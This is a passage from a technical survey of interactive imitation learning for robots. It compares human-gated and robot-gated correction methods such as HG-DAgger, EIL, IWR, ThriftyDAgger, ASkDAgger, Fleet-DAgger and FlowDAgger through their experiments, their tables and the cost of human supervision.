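HG-DAgger discards all data recorded while the policy acts by itself. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that this wastes information, because a supervisor who lets the car continue is also indicating that its driving is acceptable. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the person accepts any action that is good enough and takes over as soon as one is not.

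EIL learns a value function, Q(s, a), which scores action a in state s. High scores are bad, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. Each run adds constraints of three kinds:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions the person allowed
- Q(s, a) > B for the policy's last few actions before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a the person took, compared with every alternative a′

B is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and its exact value does not matter. Training minimises the total amount by which the scores break these constraints.

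Suppose the policy drives for 45 steps and the person drives for the next 15. Of these 60 steps, HG-DAgger learns only from the person's 15. If EIL treats the 15 steps before the takeover as bad, it learns from all 60, treating the policy's first 30 actions as acceptable, its next 15 as unacceptable, and the person's 15 as actions to copy.

Spencer and colleagues prove that the first two kinds of constraint are enough to learn to avoid takeovers about as well as the available policies allow, so in principle the person would need only a stop button. They also show that a policy trained only on recoveries can copy each one perfectly and still keep needing takeovers, because recoveries alone don't train it to avoid the situations that require them.

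They tested EIL on a car one tenth of normal size, with a person as the expert. The car had to learn to take a sharp right turn without a collision, starting from very bad settings and one demonstration. It chose among 64 short manoeuvres, using a linear score based on a few features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. These are the numbers of steps before each policy consistently avoided collisions, along with the jerkiness of the steering at the end of training:

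| Method | Steps under human control | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | not reached after 1,680 | not reached after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL's 311 steps took about one minute. At that rate, training took nearly four minutes of driving, all of which the person had to watch. HG-DAgger avoided collisions after half as much driving and with fewer human steps, but its final policy wove from side to side. Most of its data were abrupt recoveries, since it had only one demonstration to balance them. The 10,000 initial labels in Kelly and colleagues' experiment would have made this imbalance much smaller. EIL's benefit on the physical car was therefore smoother driving, though in simulation it also needed the fewest expert labels.

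A supervisor may have no reason to step in even when the policy is achieving nothing. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose supervisor takes over when it descends too fast near the ground. The policy can avoid takeovers by landing well or by never approaching the ground. To tell these policies apart, the learner also needs information from the corrective actions or from its initial policy.

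### Giving corrections more weight

Errors matter more in robot manipulation than on an open road. A robot putting a coffee pod into a machine must make a series of precise movements, and a small error at the rim ruins the attempt. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, use the term "bottlenecks" for stages that need this precision. They argue that people tend to take over just before a bottleneck and return control just after it, so the timing of a takeover shows where the difficult part is.

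Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), trains on the robot's own actions as well as the person's. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both, so if a dataset has 9,000 robot actions and 1,000 human ones, each human action counts nine times as much as a robot action. Including the robot's actions keeps the new policy close to the old one. Without them, the new policy might behave so differently that it fails in new places and rarely reaches the states the person corrected.

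In the tests, operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser and controlled it by moving a smartphone. One operator taught the arm to thread a rod through a ring, and three taught it to load a coffee machine and close the lid. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations, then did three rounds of corrections for each interactive method. A comparison set of full demonstrations contained about as many human actions as the corrections.

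| Method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Robot and human actions without extra weight | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

HG-DAgger did no better than full demonstrations on threading and only slightly better on the coffee machine, where results varied by about ten points. Keeping the robot's actions did not help by itself either. The improvement came from the weighting, even on recordings that the operators had made for HG-DAgger. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained IWR on those recordings, it succeeded 87.3 per cent of the time on threading and 85.6 per cent on the coffee machine.

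The experiments did not test giving extra weight to the same bottlenecks in the full demonstrations, so some of IWR's advantage might come from practising the difficult parts more often, regardless of whether a person or the policy brought the robot to them. Repeated rounds of correction had only a modest benefit. When one operator collected all the corrections in a single round, success was about the same on threading and roughly 7 per cent lower on the coffee machine.

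### How good the corrections are

HG-DAgger and IWR both copy the person's corrections, and IWR gives them extra weight, which also increases the effect of any mistakes in them. *Q-OIL*, the study of eight supervisors, used a trained network to estimate how many steps remained to the goal after each action, so its distances are approximate. After a demonstrated action, the robot was on average 1.91 times as far from the goal as after the best possible action. After a corrective action, it was 3.16 times as far. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it began.

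One reason for the mismatch is that a task may have several good solutions. A supervisor might steer the arm to grasp an object from the left while the policy is learning to grasp it from the right. Either grasp can work, but a policy trained to copy both may not settle on one. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as suggestions about what to try and uses reinforcement learning to select which to keep. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, this method produced better policies than HG-DAgger. Unlike ordinary imitation learning, it needs a signal that shows when the task has succeeded.

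This and the results of Laskey and colleagues suggest that people give their best actions in full demonstrations. It is less certain whether takeovers are better than labels from a video, because neither study compared them on the same task.

### Late takeovers

EIL depends on the person stepping in as soon as the policy does something unacceptable. In the *Q-OIL* study, the quality of the robot's current action was a poor predictor of whether the supervisor would take over. Supervisors tended to step in when progress stalled, but even a rule based on this pattern caught only 61 per cent of the moments when people were in control, and 82 per cent of its alarms were false. People's timing is therefore hard to predict from the task alone, which is a problem for both EIL and simulated human gates.

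Zhu and colleagues, who studied delayed takeovers partly with human supervisors, tested EIL on a simulated motorway. EIL collided or left the road in every run, compared with 85 per cent of runs for HG-DAgger, and travelled only a quarter as far. When a supervisor reacts late, EIL learns that many of the actions that led to the danger are acceptable, because they came too early to count as bad. On a simulated roundabout, however, the two methods completed the task about equally often.

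Delays also lowered HG-DAgger's score by about 20 per cent on the simulated walking body, where a program acted as the expert. With datasets of equal size, it scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

In Zhu and colleagues' own method, supervisors rate their delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, when the crash has already happened or is unavoidable. On the motorway, its policy travelled 928 units, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. The distance fell to 706 when the researchers replaced the ratings with the delay they had asked the supervisors to aim for. The ratings are clearly useful, but the motorway data contained more than 2,200 takeovers, which is far more than a few corrections. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable when a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

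### Differences between teachers

People also differ in how long they wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded runs and could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new destination. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Timing depended more on the tunnel than on experience. The statistical test treated all 108 decisions as independent, although each person made four, so it overstates how certain the difference between groups is.

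Jiang and colleagues did not train a policy on these interventions, but a simulation in the EIL research shows why the difference could matter. Spencer and colleagues varied how strict a programmed supervisor was. A very strict supervisor used more expert actions and kept the policy from making mistakes it could have learned from, while a very lenient one hardly ever corrected the policy. In a longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), the supervisor judged similar-looking situations inconsistently, and EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

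Some differences between people shrink with practice, or as the policy improves. In *I3L*, three operators with different amounts of experience each supervised 75 attempts by a robot arm to hang up a mug, over three rounds. They controlled the arm for 16.1, 34.6 and 16.4 per cent of the time in the first round, and for 11.8, 19.9 and 14.7 per cent over all three. If the rounds were equally long, the averages for the last two rounds were about 10, 13 and 14 per cent, so the operator who had intervened most was by then close to the others. Each operator trained their own series of policies, so it is unclear from these figures whether the people or the policies changed more.

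Because supervisors have different habits, some methods model the supervisor. *MILE* (2025) fits a model of when and how people intervene and uses it to train the policy. Ten people tried it on a physical robot, and in one test they corrected only five runs before it retrained the policy. Most rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate, but such ratings are weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

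### The cost of watching

The same studies show how much a person watches in order to supply a minute of corrections:

| Experiment | Share of time in control | Watching per minute in control |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, small car | 40% | 1.5 minutes |
| EIL, small car | 28% | 2.6 minutes |
| *Q-OIL*, eight supervisors | about 20% | 4 minutes |
| *I3L*, three operators | 12–20% | 4–7.5 minutes |

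The better the policy gets, the longer the person has to wait for the next mistake. When the person is in control 20 per cent of the time, a minute of corrections takes five minutes to collect. If a minute of watching counts the same as a minute of driving, that minute of corrections has to be as useful as five minutes of demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues matched the number of human actions, so the operators who gave full demonstrations did not get extra time to match the time others spent watching. If they had, IWR's advantage of 11 to 23 points over demonstrations might be smaller or disappear.

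Watching a robot may be less tiring than controlling it, or more tiring if the person must be ready to react at any moment. Spencer and colleagues described takeovers as natural and undemanding but acknowledged that supervision still requires alertness. They planned a user study to test the claim.

More recent studies measure the strain with questionnaires. *Easy-IIL* (2026) uses both the share of human actions in the data and a workload score, which averages six ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Unlike the first measure, the score can also reflect the strain of watching. *BlenDAgger* (2026) also uses questionnaires to compare its form of shared control with HG-DAgger. Fourteen people with little robotics experience used both methods in two-hour sessions. They all corrected the same two policies, which makes the ratings easier to compare. However, this also means the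 study cannot show whether corrections that are easier to give lead to better policies.

Even when taking over is less work, a person still has to watch for the right moment to do it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, gives the burden of constant monitoring as the reason for robot-gated methods. Jiang and colleagues conclude from their tunnel study that supervisors need both the freedom to step in and a robot that can ask for help.

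## Experiments in which the robot asks for help

If the robot decides when to ask, the person can do other work between requests, but requests interrupt that work. LazyDAgger's burden formula includes the time the person takes to switch between tasks, which a count of requests leaves out. The count also ignores timing, even though six requests spread over an hour interrupt the person six times and six in a row from queued robots interrupt them only once.

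### Fewer but longer takeovers

SafeDAgger, whose second network predicts where the policy and the expert will differ, tends to produce many short takeovers. The same prediction decides when help starts and when it ends, so control can pass back and forth whenever the prediction hovers around the threshold. Hoque and colleagues gave LazyDAgger a separate rule for each direction:

- While the robot is in control, the expert takes over if the network predicts a difference above a threshold, β_H.
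- While the expert is in control, the computer compares the expert's actual action with the one the policy would have chosen. The robot regains control only when the difference falls below a lower threshold, β_R.

AutoIntervene later used a similar gap between its two thresholds. LazyDAgger's rule for ending help is also more reliable because the expert's action is known by then, so the rule needs no prediction. During a takeover, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the expert's commands so the recordings cover more of the states around the point of difficulty.

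Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on three simulated robots, using trained networks as experts. LazyDAgger made 79 per cent fewer switches on HalfCheetah, 56 per cent fewer on Walker2D and 46 per cent fewer on Ant, and its policies performed as well or better. However, it needed far more expert actions on Ant. Counting both switches and actions, LazyDAgger took less of the expert's time on HalfCheetah regardless of how long a switch took. On Walker2D it took less only if a switch lasted more than 4.3 steps, and on Ant only if a switch lasted more than 7.6.

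They also tested the rules with a person and a physical robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line up its corners and fold it into a triangle. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn from the help, so this experiment measures how useful the help was during the task. These are the totals for ten runs:

| Rule for asking | Runs completed | Switches of control | Human actions | Robot actions |
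|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

An average takeover lasted just over one action with SafeDAgger and about four with LazyDAgger. Lining up the corners takes several precise actions in a row, and SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot partway through. If a switch takes as long as five actions, SafeDAgger's runs took as much of the person's time as 299 actions, and LazyDAgger's took as much as 148. SafeDAgger would have taken less time only if a switch took less than about a quarter as long as an action.

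### Novelty, risk and a target rate

LazyDAgger can still ask needlessly when a different action would do as well, and a rule based only on unfamiliar states can miss a bottleneck that the policy has seen many times. In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues therefore combined a novelty score with an estimate of whether the policy will finish the task:

1. Five networks learn the task, and the novelty of a state is the variance of their actions, as in EnsembleDAgger.
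2. Another network learns Q(s, a), the estimated probability that the robot will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The risk of a state is 1 − Q(s, π(s)).
3. The user picks a target rate for requests, such as 1 per cent of steps. The computer sets each threshold so that only this share of the states the robot has visited lies above it.
4. The person takes over if either score exceeds its threshold.
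5. The robot regains control when the policy's action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states the robot has visited.
6. After each run, the policy retrains on the person's actions, and the computer recalculates the thresholds.

Training Q requires a way to detect when the task is complete. The target value is 1 in a completed state and, in any other state, 0.9999 times the network's estimate for the next state, so high values spread backwards from successes through the run. A state 100 steps before a certain success scores about 0.99, and a state from which half the attempts fail scores about 0.5. The estimate only has to separate risky states from safe ones, which is easier than using it to choose actions.

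The target rate replaces four thresholds that someone would otherwise have to tune. But a threshold defined as a percentage of visited states triggers requests at a similar rate however good the policy is. *ASkDAgger* (2025) criticises this because a policy that often fails needs more help than one that rarely fails.

### A ring, a cable and a budget

Hoque and colleagues first tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. A person supplied 30 demonstrations (2,687 state-action pairs) and then helped through a keyboard during 10,000 steps of training. BC received extra demonstrations instead. Each final policy made 100 attempts alone and, except for BC, 20 more with a person available to help:

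| Method | Takeovers in training | Human actions after the first 30 demonstrations | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | – | 1,317 | 24% | – |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk score | 87 | 936 | 49% | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty score | 60 | 2,555 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
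| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it used more than three times as many extra human actions as BC and more than twice as many as HG-DAgger. The target rate of 1 per cent limits how often takeovers begin but not how long they last. Takeovers averaged 49 actions, so the person was in control for 42 per cent of the training steps. The takeovers were probably this long because the robot cannot regain control in a state whose risk is above the median, although it handles many such states by itself.

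The amount of data does not fully explain the results, since the version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty score received more human actions than HG-DAgger and still did worse. On a harder block-stacking task, however, ThriftyDAgger used about 47 per cent more human actions than HG-DAgger and succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, while HG-DAgger succeeded in 56. The tests therefore do not show that ThriftyDAgger's requests are better timed than a person's takeovers.

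ThriftyDAgger's clearer advantage is that nobody has to watch the robot while it acts on its own. HG-DAgger requires a person's attention for all 10,000 steps. ThriftyDAgger requires 4,153 steps of human control and 168 switches, which together take less time than 10,000 steps if each switch takes less than about 35 steps.

In the physical test, a surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by small camera images. All methods started with 25 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then had 1,500 more steps of training. Working without help afterwards, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts. The two had received similar amounts of help, with 347 human actions in 27 takeovers for ThriftyDAgger and 301 in 31 for HG-DAgger. BC failed every time, but it had received no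 extra data to match the corrections.

### Three robots and a memory game

To measure the effect on a person's other work, Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Each robot was placing a ring over a cylinder. Between requests, the participants played a game in which they had to remember the positions of face-down cards and find matching pairs. A chime told them when a robot needed help, and robots that asked at the same time waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, the participants did not play but watched all three robots and decided when to step in. Everyone used all four methods in random order, for 350 steps each. The table shows the averages:

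| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed by the robots | Pairs found | Time at the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 per cent more tasks than with the next best method, and the participants found 58 per cent more pairs. The participants also rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger as less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other two methods. Following three robots at once was difficult, and the robots using SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar situations.

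The game results are only weak evidence about how much interruptions themselves hurt performance. In sessions of a little over ten minutes, participants had about 165 seconds away from the controls with SafeDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 260 with ThriftyDAgger. During that time, they found about 6.4 pairs a minute with both SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, although SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, and 7.6 a minute with ThriftyDAgger. Most of the difference in scores therefore came from having more time to play. Longer interruptions to harder work, such as writing, might do more damage, but this study did not test that.

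Even with ThriftyDAgger, the participants spent 58 per cent of the session at the controls, so one person could hardly have supervised many more robots of this quality. The study measured how well people and robots worked together, so it does not show how much the policies learned from ten different teachers.

### Showing the plan with the question

In all these methods, the person has to take the controls whenever the robot asks, even if the robot's next action would have been right. In ASkDAgger, the robot shows its plan first. The method is meant for robots that already have skills such as grasping and placing, so the policy only has to choose details. For example, a plan might specify the points in the image where the robot will pick up an object and put it down. The person can approve the plan, show the correct one by clicking on the image, or relabel a wrong plan. If the command was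 to pick up the red bolt and the robot planned to pick up the yellow one, the person can relabel the plan as a correct example for "yellow bolt".

The method has three components. One of them, Foresight Interactive Experience Replay (FIER), turns the approved and relabelled plans into training examples. The other two determine when the robot asks for help and which examples it trains on.

S-Aware Gating (SAG) sets the threshold for asking. The user chooses a target, for instance that the robot should ask about 90 per cent of its wrong plans. This share is called the sensitivity. SAG can instead aim for a share of correct plans to carry out without a question, or for a minimum success rate. It works from recent answers:

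1. The computer adjusts older uncertainty scores, because the policy's uncertainty falls as it learns.
2. It fits a curve that gives the probability of a wrong plan at each level of uncertainty.
3. Plans that the teacher never saw have no verdict, so the computer draws a likely one for each from the curve.
4. It finds the threshold that would have met the target, repeats the random draws several times and takes the median threshold.

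The robot also asks about some plans at random, whatever their uncertainty. If the threshold alone catches a share s of the wrong plans and the robot asks at random with probability p, the total share is

s + p(1 − s)

With p at 0.2 and a target of 0.9, the threshold itself has to catch 87.5 per cent. In a test on images of handwritten digits, SAG came very close to every target it could reach. With a target of 90 per cent and p at 0.1, it queried 89.9 per cent of the wrong answers, but over the whole of training it also unnecessarily queried around 45 per cent of the right ones.

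Prioritized Interactive Experience Replay (PIER) decides how often training repeats each example. Its priority is

1 − r(b^(1−c) − 1)/(b − 1)

where r is 1 for an approved plan, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for an example without a verdict. The number c rises from 0 to 1 with the policy's uncertainty and the age of the example, and b is a setting above 1. A new example in which the policy was confident and wrong has c = 0 and gets a priority of 2. If the policy was confident and right, the priority is 0. As c approaches 1, both priorities approach 1, because an old verdict says little about the current policy.

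*ASkDAgger* tested the whole method on simulated packing and sorting tasks, with a program as the teacher. Every method collected 300 demonstrations with each of ten policies. ASkDAgger performed as well as or better than SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a simpler active learner, and needed the teacher to demonstrate the correct action less often. It did better on objects that never appeared in the training commands, because the robot had sometimes picked one up by mistake and the teacher had relabelled the plan.

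ASkDAgger reduces the number of correct actions the teacher has to show, but not the number of questions. If approving a plan takes as much effort as showing the right action, ASkDAgger has no clear advantage on familiar objects. If relabelling takes as much effort too, ASkDAgger requires the most effort of all the methods during training. In the assembly task, where a physical arm inserted bolts into a model engine, approving a plan took the teacher 3.7 seconds on average, about half as long as showing the right action. But the robot still has to carry out an approved plan, so the whole process takes 37 seconds instead of 40.

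### A program that helps before the person does

*Easy-IIL* (2026) reduces human work in another way, by putting a programmed assistant between the policy and the person. The assistant needs a single human demonstration. It finds the demonstrated object in the current camera image, calculates how far the object has moved and turned, and adjusts the recorded path to match. The person divides the recording once into segments of free movement and segments close to an object, where precision matters.

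The assistant then records nine more demonstrations, and a first policy learns from all ten. In four further rounds, the policy and the assistant take turns in blocks of eight actions. On average, the assistant acts in 70 per cent of the blocks in the first round and 24 per cent in the fourth. It always acts when the robot is close to an object. The person takes over only if the task is about to fail. Training excludes the policy's own actions.

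Ten people tried the method on two simulated tasks, and five of them also used it on a physical arm. The success rates of the final policies were within 4 per cent of those for HG-DAgger, IWR and another method with human-timed takeovers. The share of human actions in the data was nine to ten times lower. Participants then rated their workload from 0 to 100. The table compares Easy-IIL with the best-rated of the three older methods:

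| Task | Older method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball into a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into a saucepan, then the lid (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup onto a holder (physical) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into a cooker, then the lid (physical) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The workload fell by a little more than half, while the number of human actions fell by about 90 per cent. Much of the remaining workload may come from watching the robot, because it does not call for help and the person has to notice when a task is about to fail.

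The benefit is less clear when the policy is compared with the assistant itself. The policy trained on 30 recordings succeeded in 90.0 per cent of runs on the basketball task and 86.1 per cent on the chicken task, while the assistant succeeded in 91.7 and 88.9 per cent, so the team could have used the assistant and skipped the training. The policy did better than the assistant on both tasks only with 50 recordings or more, and reached 97.8 and 94.4 per cent with 80. The approach also depends on tasks in which moving a recorded path to the object's new position usually works, and this would be hard to do with a crumpled cloth.

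### Sharing a few people among many robots

When several robots need help at once, someone or something has to decide who goes first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied robots that all use the same policy and learn from one another's corrections. At every step, the computer assigns people to robots:

1. It gives each robot a priority score of zero or more.
2. A person who is resetting a robot finishes the job. A person who is controlling one stays for a minimum number of steps, so that control does not switch too often.
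3. After that, the person stays if the robot still has a high priority.
4. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest score that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if people are free.

Different ways of calculating the score give different versions of the method. The version Hoque and colleagues proposed, C.U.R., ranks stuck robots first, then those with high uncertainty, then those at high risk of getting stuck. Early in training, though, it leaves stuck robots waiting so that people can spend their time correcting robots instead of resetting ones that will soon fail again.

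To compare the versions, they defined the return on human effort as

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earned one point, and human time was the number of steps spent helping, in hundreds. With 10 people and 100 robots, 1,000 completed tasks and 50,000 steps of help give 0.1 × 1,000/501, or about 0.20. If the robots complete as many tasks with half the help, the return is about 0.40. The ratio can mislead when the robots get very little help. In one simulated task, a version that ranked robots only by uncertainty had a high return early in training, although it had completed very few tasks.

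The simulations had 100 robots and 10 programmed supervisors. C.U.R. completed the most tasks during training and had the highest return in all three environments, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The researchers then ran the final policies for another 10,000 steps in which the supervisors only reset stuck robots. The numbers of completed tasks were:

| How the policy got its extra data | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Hand turning a cube |
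|---|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Help for randomly chosen robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Help for uncertain robots first, then stuck ones | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Expert in control throughout, for comparison | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random help, more demonstrations and C.U.R. used about the same amount of expert time. The largest gain came from replacing demonstrations with help in the states the robots had reached. Ranking the robots made much less difference to the final policy, and on the hand task random help produced a better policy than C.U.R. Ranking helped more with getting work done during training.

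On the two walking tasks, the return on human effort was highest with 10 supervisors for the 100 robots. Adding supervisors increased the number of completed tasks, but 50 did little better than 25. A single supervisor spent all their time on resets and still could not keep up. These results assume that a supervisor can move to another robot without delay and immediately understand its situation, which favours frequent requests. A minimum of five steps per takeover worked better than a minimum of one or 20, but longer takeovers would probably work better with real switching times.

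In a small physical experiment, two of the researchers helped four robot arms push blocks to a target, partly over the internet. C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poorer guide with human teachers, who may choose either of two equally good pushes.

### When the robot fails to ask

A person who is busy elsewhere cannot correct a mistake unless the robot asks. In the cloth experiment, both of LazyDAgger's failed runs and three of SafeDAgger's eight ended because the robot did not ask for help. The same weakness appeared in the ring task. With a person ready to help, HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in all 20 runs, while LazyDAgger's failed in nine. Some of those failures may have come from returning control too early instead of not asking. The version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty score made only 12 requests in 20 runs and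 failed in eight of those runs.

These errors are hard to correct because a missed request leaves no answer to learn from. TimelyDAgger, for example, lowers its threshold when the expert has to begin by undoing the robot's last movement, but it gets this evidence only when the robot has asked for help. *ASkDAgger* reports that SAG was set to query 90 per cent of the wrong answers in the digit test but queried only 63 per cent when it had no estimated verdicts for the answers that the teacher never saw. Nearly all the verdicts it had were for uncertain answers, so it underestimated how often confident ones were wrong.

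Random questions can reveal confident mistakes, much like the extra checks in LEAQI, but they take a lot of effort when mistakes are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 confident plans and 10 are wrong. Asking about a random fifth of the plans takes 200 questions and finds about two of the mistakes. The robot carries out the other eight or so. PIER gives the mistakes it finds the highest priority in training.

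ThriftyDAgger uses test runs in which nobody helps to get evidence about when the robot should have asked for help. The outcomes of these runs train the risk score, so it can learn that a familiar state often leads to failure. In the cable experiment, the robot made five test runs for every 500 steps of training. Each run could last up to 100 steps, so testing could take as much robot time as training. The counts of human actions also leave out any work to reset the cable. The method requires that the robot can fail safely, which is reasonable for a cable on a table but not for a car in traffic.

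## Trials on physical robots with pretrained policies

A policy that has learned from a few demonstrations fails in many ways, so almost any good correction teaches it something. A pretrained VLA may already do most of a task. A few corrections then have to repair particular failures without damaging the rest of its behaviour. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, write the change in success rate as

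gain = pρ − (1 − p)β

where p is the share of runs that fail before the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that the correction repairs, and β is the share of earlier successes that it breaks. Suppose that a correction repairs half of the failures. If the policy fails in 60 per cent of runs, the correction helps unless it breaks at least 75 per cent of the successes. If the policy fails in only 10 per cent of runs, breaking just under 6 per cent of the successes cancels the gain.

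A correction can serve as an action to copy, as evidence for a general rule, or as extra guidance for a policy that also learns from rewards.

### Copying the corrections

The most direct approach is to add the corrections to the training data, as HG-DAgger does. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu et al., 2025) did this with a two-armed robot on wheels. Taking over two moving arms is awkward if the operator's controls are in a different position from the robot's arms. The control device therefore has motors that keep it in the same pose as the robot while the policy acts, so the operator can take over at any moment from the robot's current pose.

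The robot did not start with a pretrained VLA. Its first policy learned each task from 10 to 15 demonstrations. The researchers then compared extra demonstrations with an equal number of runs in which the operator stepped in when needed:

| Task | Recorded runs in total | First policy | Demonstrations only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting metal beams in a bin | 36 | 38.9% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
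| Carrying a beam to a distant bin | 20 | 33.3% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Four steps in a toy kitchen | 45 | 5% | 0% | 30% |

In the kitchen task, a person controlled the robot for about 10,800 steps of the interactive dataset (52 per cent), compared with 25,700 steps for the demonstrations. The lead on the bin task is only two successes in a test of 18 positions. In the carrying task, operators also noticed which starting positions the policy could not handle and set up more runs there. Demonstrations from the same positions might have closed part of the gap.

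The carrying task also shows a drawback of adding corrections one batch at a time. A policy that kept training as new data arrived succeeded in 75.0 per cent of tests, while a new policy trained from scratch on the same data reached the 91.7 per cent in the table. Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills when their training data change, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training from scratch is practical for a small policy, but for a VLA it would mean repeating the pretraining.

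### Steering a frozen policy through its noise

One way to protect a VLA's existing skills is to keep its weights fixed. A flow-matching policy turns random noise into a movement in about ten steps. For a given camera image and instruction, the noise determines the movement. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate network to choose the noise and keeps the VLA frozen.

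The operator supplies movements, not noise, so the computer has to find the noise that would have made the VLA move as the operator did. If x_k is the unfinished movement after k steps, v is the direction of change calculated by the VLA and Δt is the step size, then

x_(k+1) = x_k + Δt v(x_k)

To go backwards, the computer needs

x_k = x_(k+1) − Δt v(x_k)

Since the unknown x_k appears on both sides of the equation, the computer starts with x_(k+1) as a guess, calculates the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. For example, let v(x) = 3x, Δt = 0.1 and x_(k+1) = 1.3, so the correct x_k is 1. Five rounds give 0.91, 1.027, 0.992, 1.002 and 0.999. Repeating this for every step leads back to the noise.

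The precision of the reversal affected success on a simulated assembly task. The VLA succeeded in 64 per cent of runs before any correction. FlowDAgger raised this to 87 per cent with five rounds per step, but a simpler one-pass reversal lowered it to 59 per cent.

The small network trains on equal shares of corrections and noise from the policy's own successful runs, much as Intervention Weighted Regression balances human and robot actions. Murray and colleagues tested the method on eight physical tasks, with 30 trials for each policy. The comparison method fine-tuned the whole VLA on demonstrations:

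| Task | Runs with corrections | Before | Fine-tuning | FlowDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 5 | 73% | 80% | 90% |
| Stacking glassware | 5 | 26% | 53% | 76% |
| Pushing a button | 10 | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Moving a slider | 5 | 36% | 43% | 66% |
| Pulling a wire | 10 | 40% | 53% | 70% |
| Stacking Jenga blocks | 5 | 76% | 90% | 86% |
| Packing a toolbox | 10 | 13% | 63% | 80% |
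| Inserting a plug | 20 | 60% | 66% | 72% |

With 30 trials per policy and success rates around 70 per cent, two policies must differ by about seven successes before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On four tasks, FlowDAgger improves on the original VLA by clearly more than that. Its lead over fine-tuning is about seven successes on two tasks and smaller on the rest, but over all eight tasks it averages 77 per cent against 65 per cent for fine-tuning, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

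The advantage depends on how the system applies the corrections. In a simulation with 12 tasks, FlowDAgger averaged 78 per cent, while fine-tuning on full demonstrations averaged 71 per cent. Two methods that learned from human-gated corrections in more common ways averaged 68 and 64 per cent. One adjusted a small set of the VLA's weights, and the other added a learned correction to the VLA's movements.

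Murray and colleagues also measured forgetting in simulation. They taught π0.5 to use a hammer, then tested it on five other tasks that it had almost mastered:

| Method | Hammer | Average on the five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations | 80% | 2% |
| Corrections used to adjust some weights | 68% | 30% |
| Corrections added to the movements | 56% | 69% |
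| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% |

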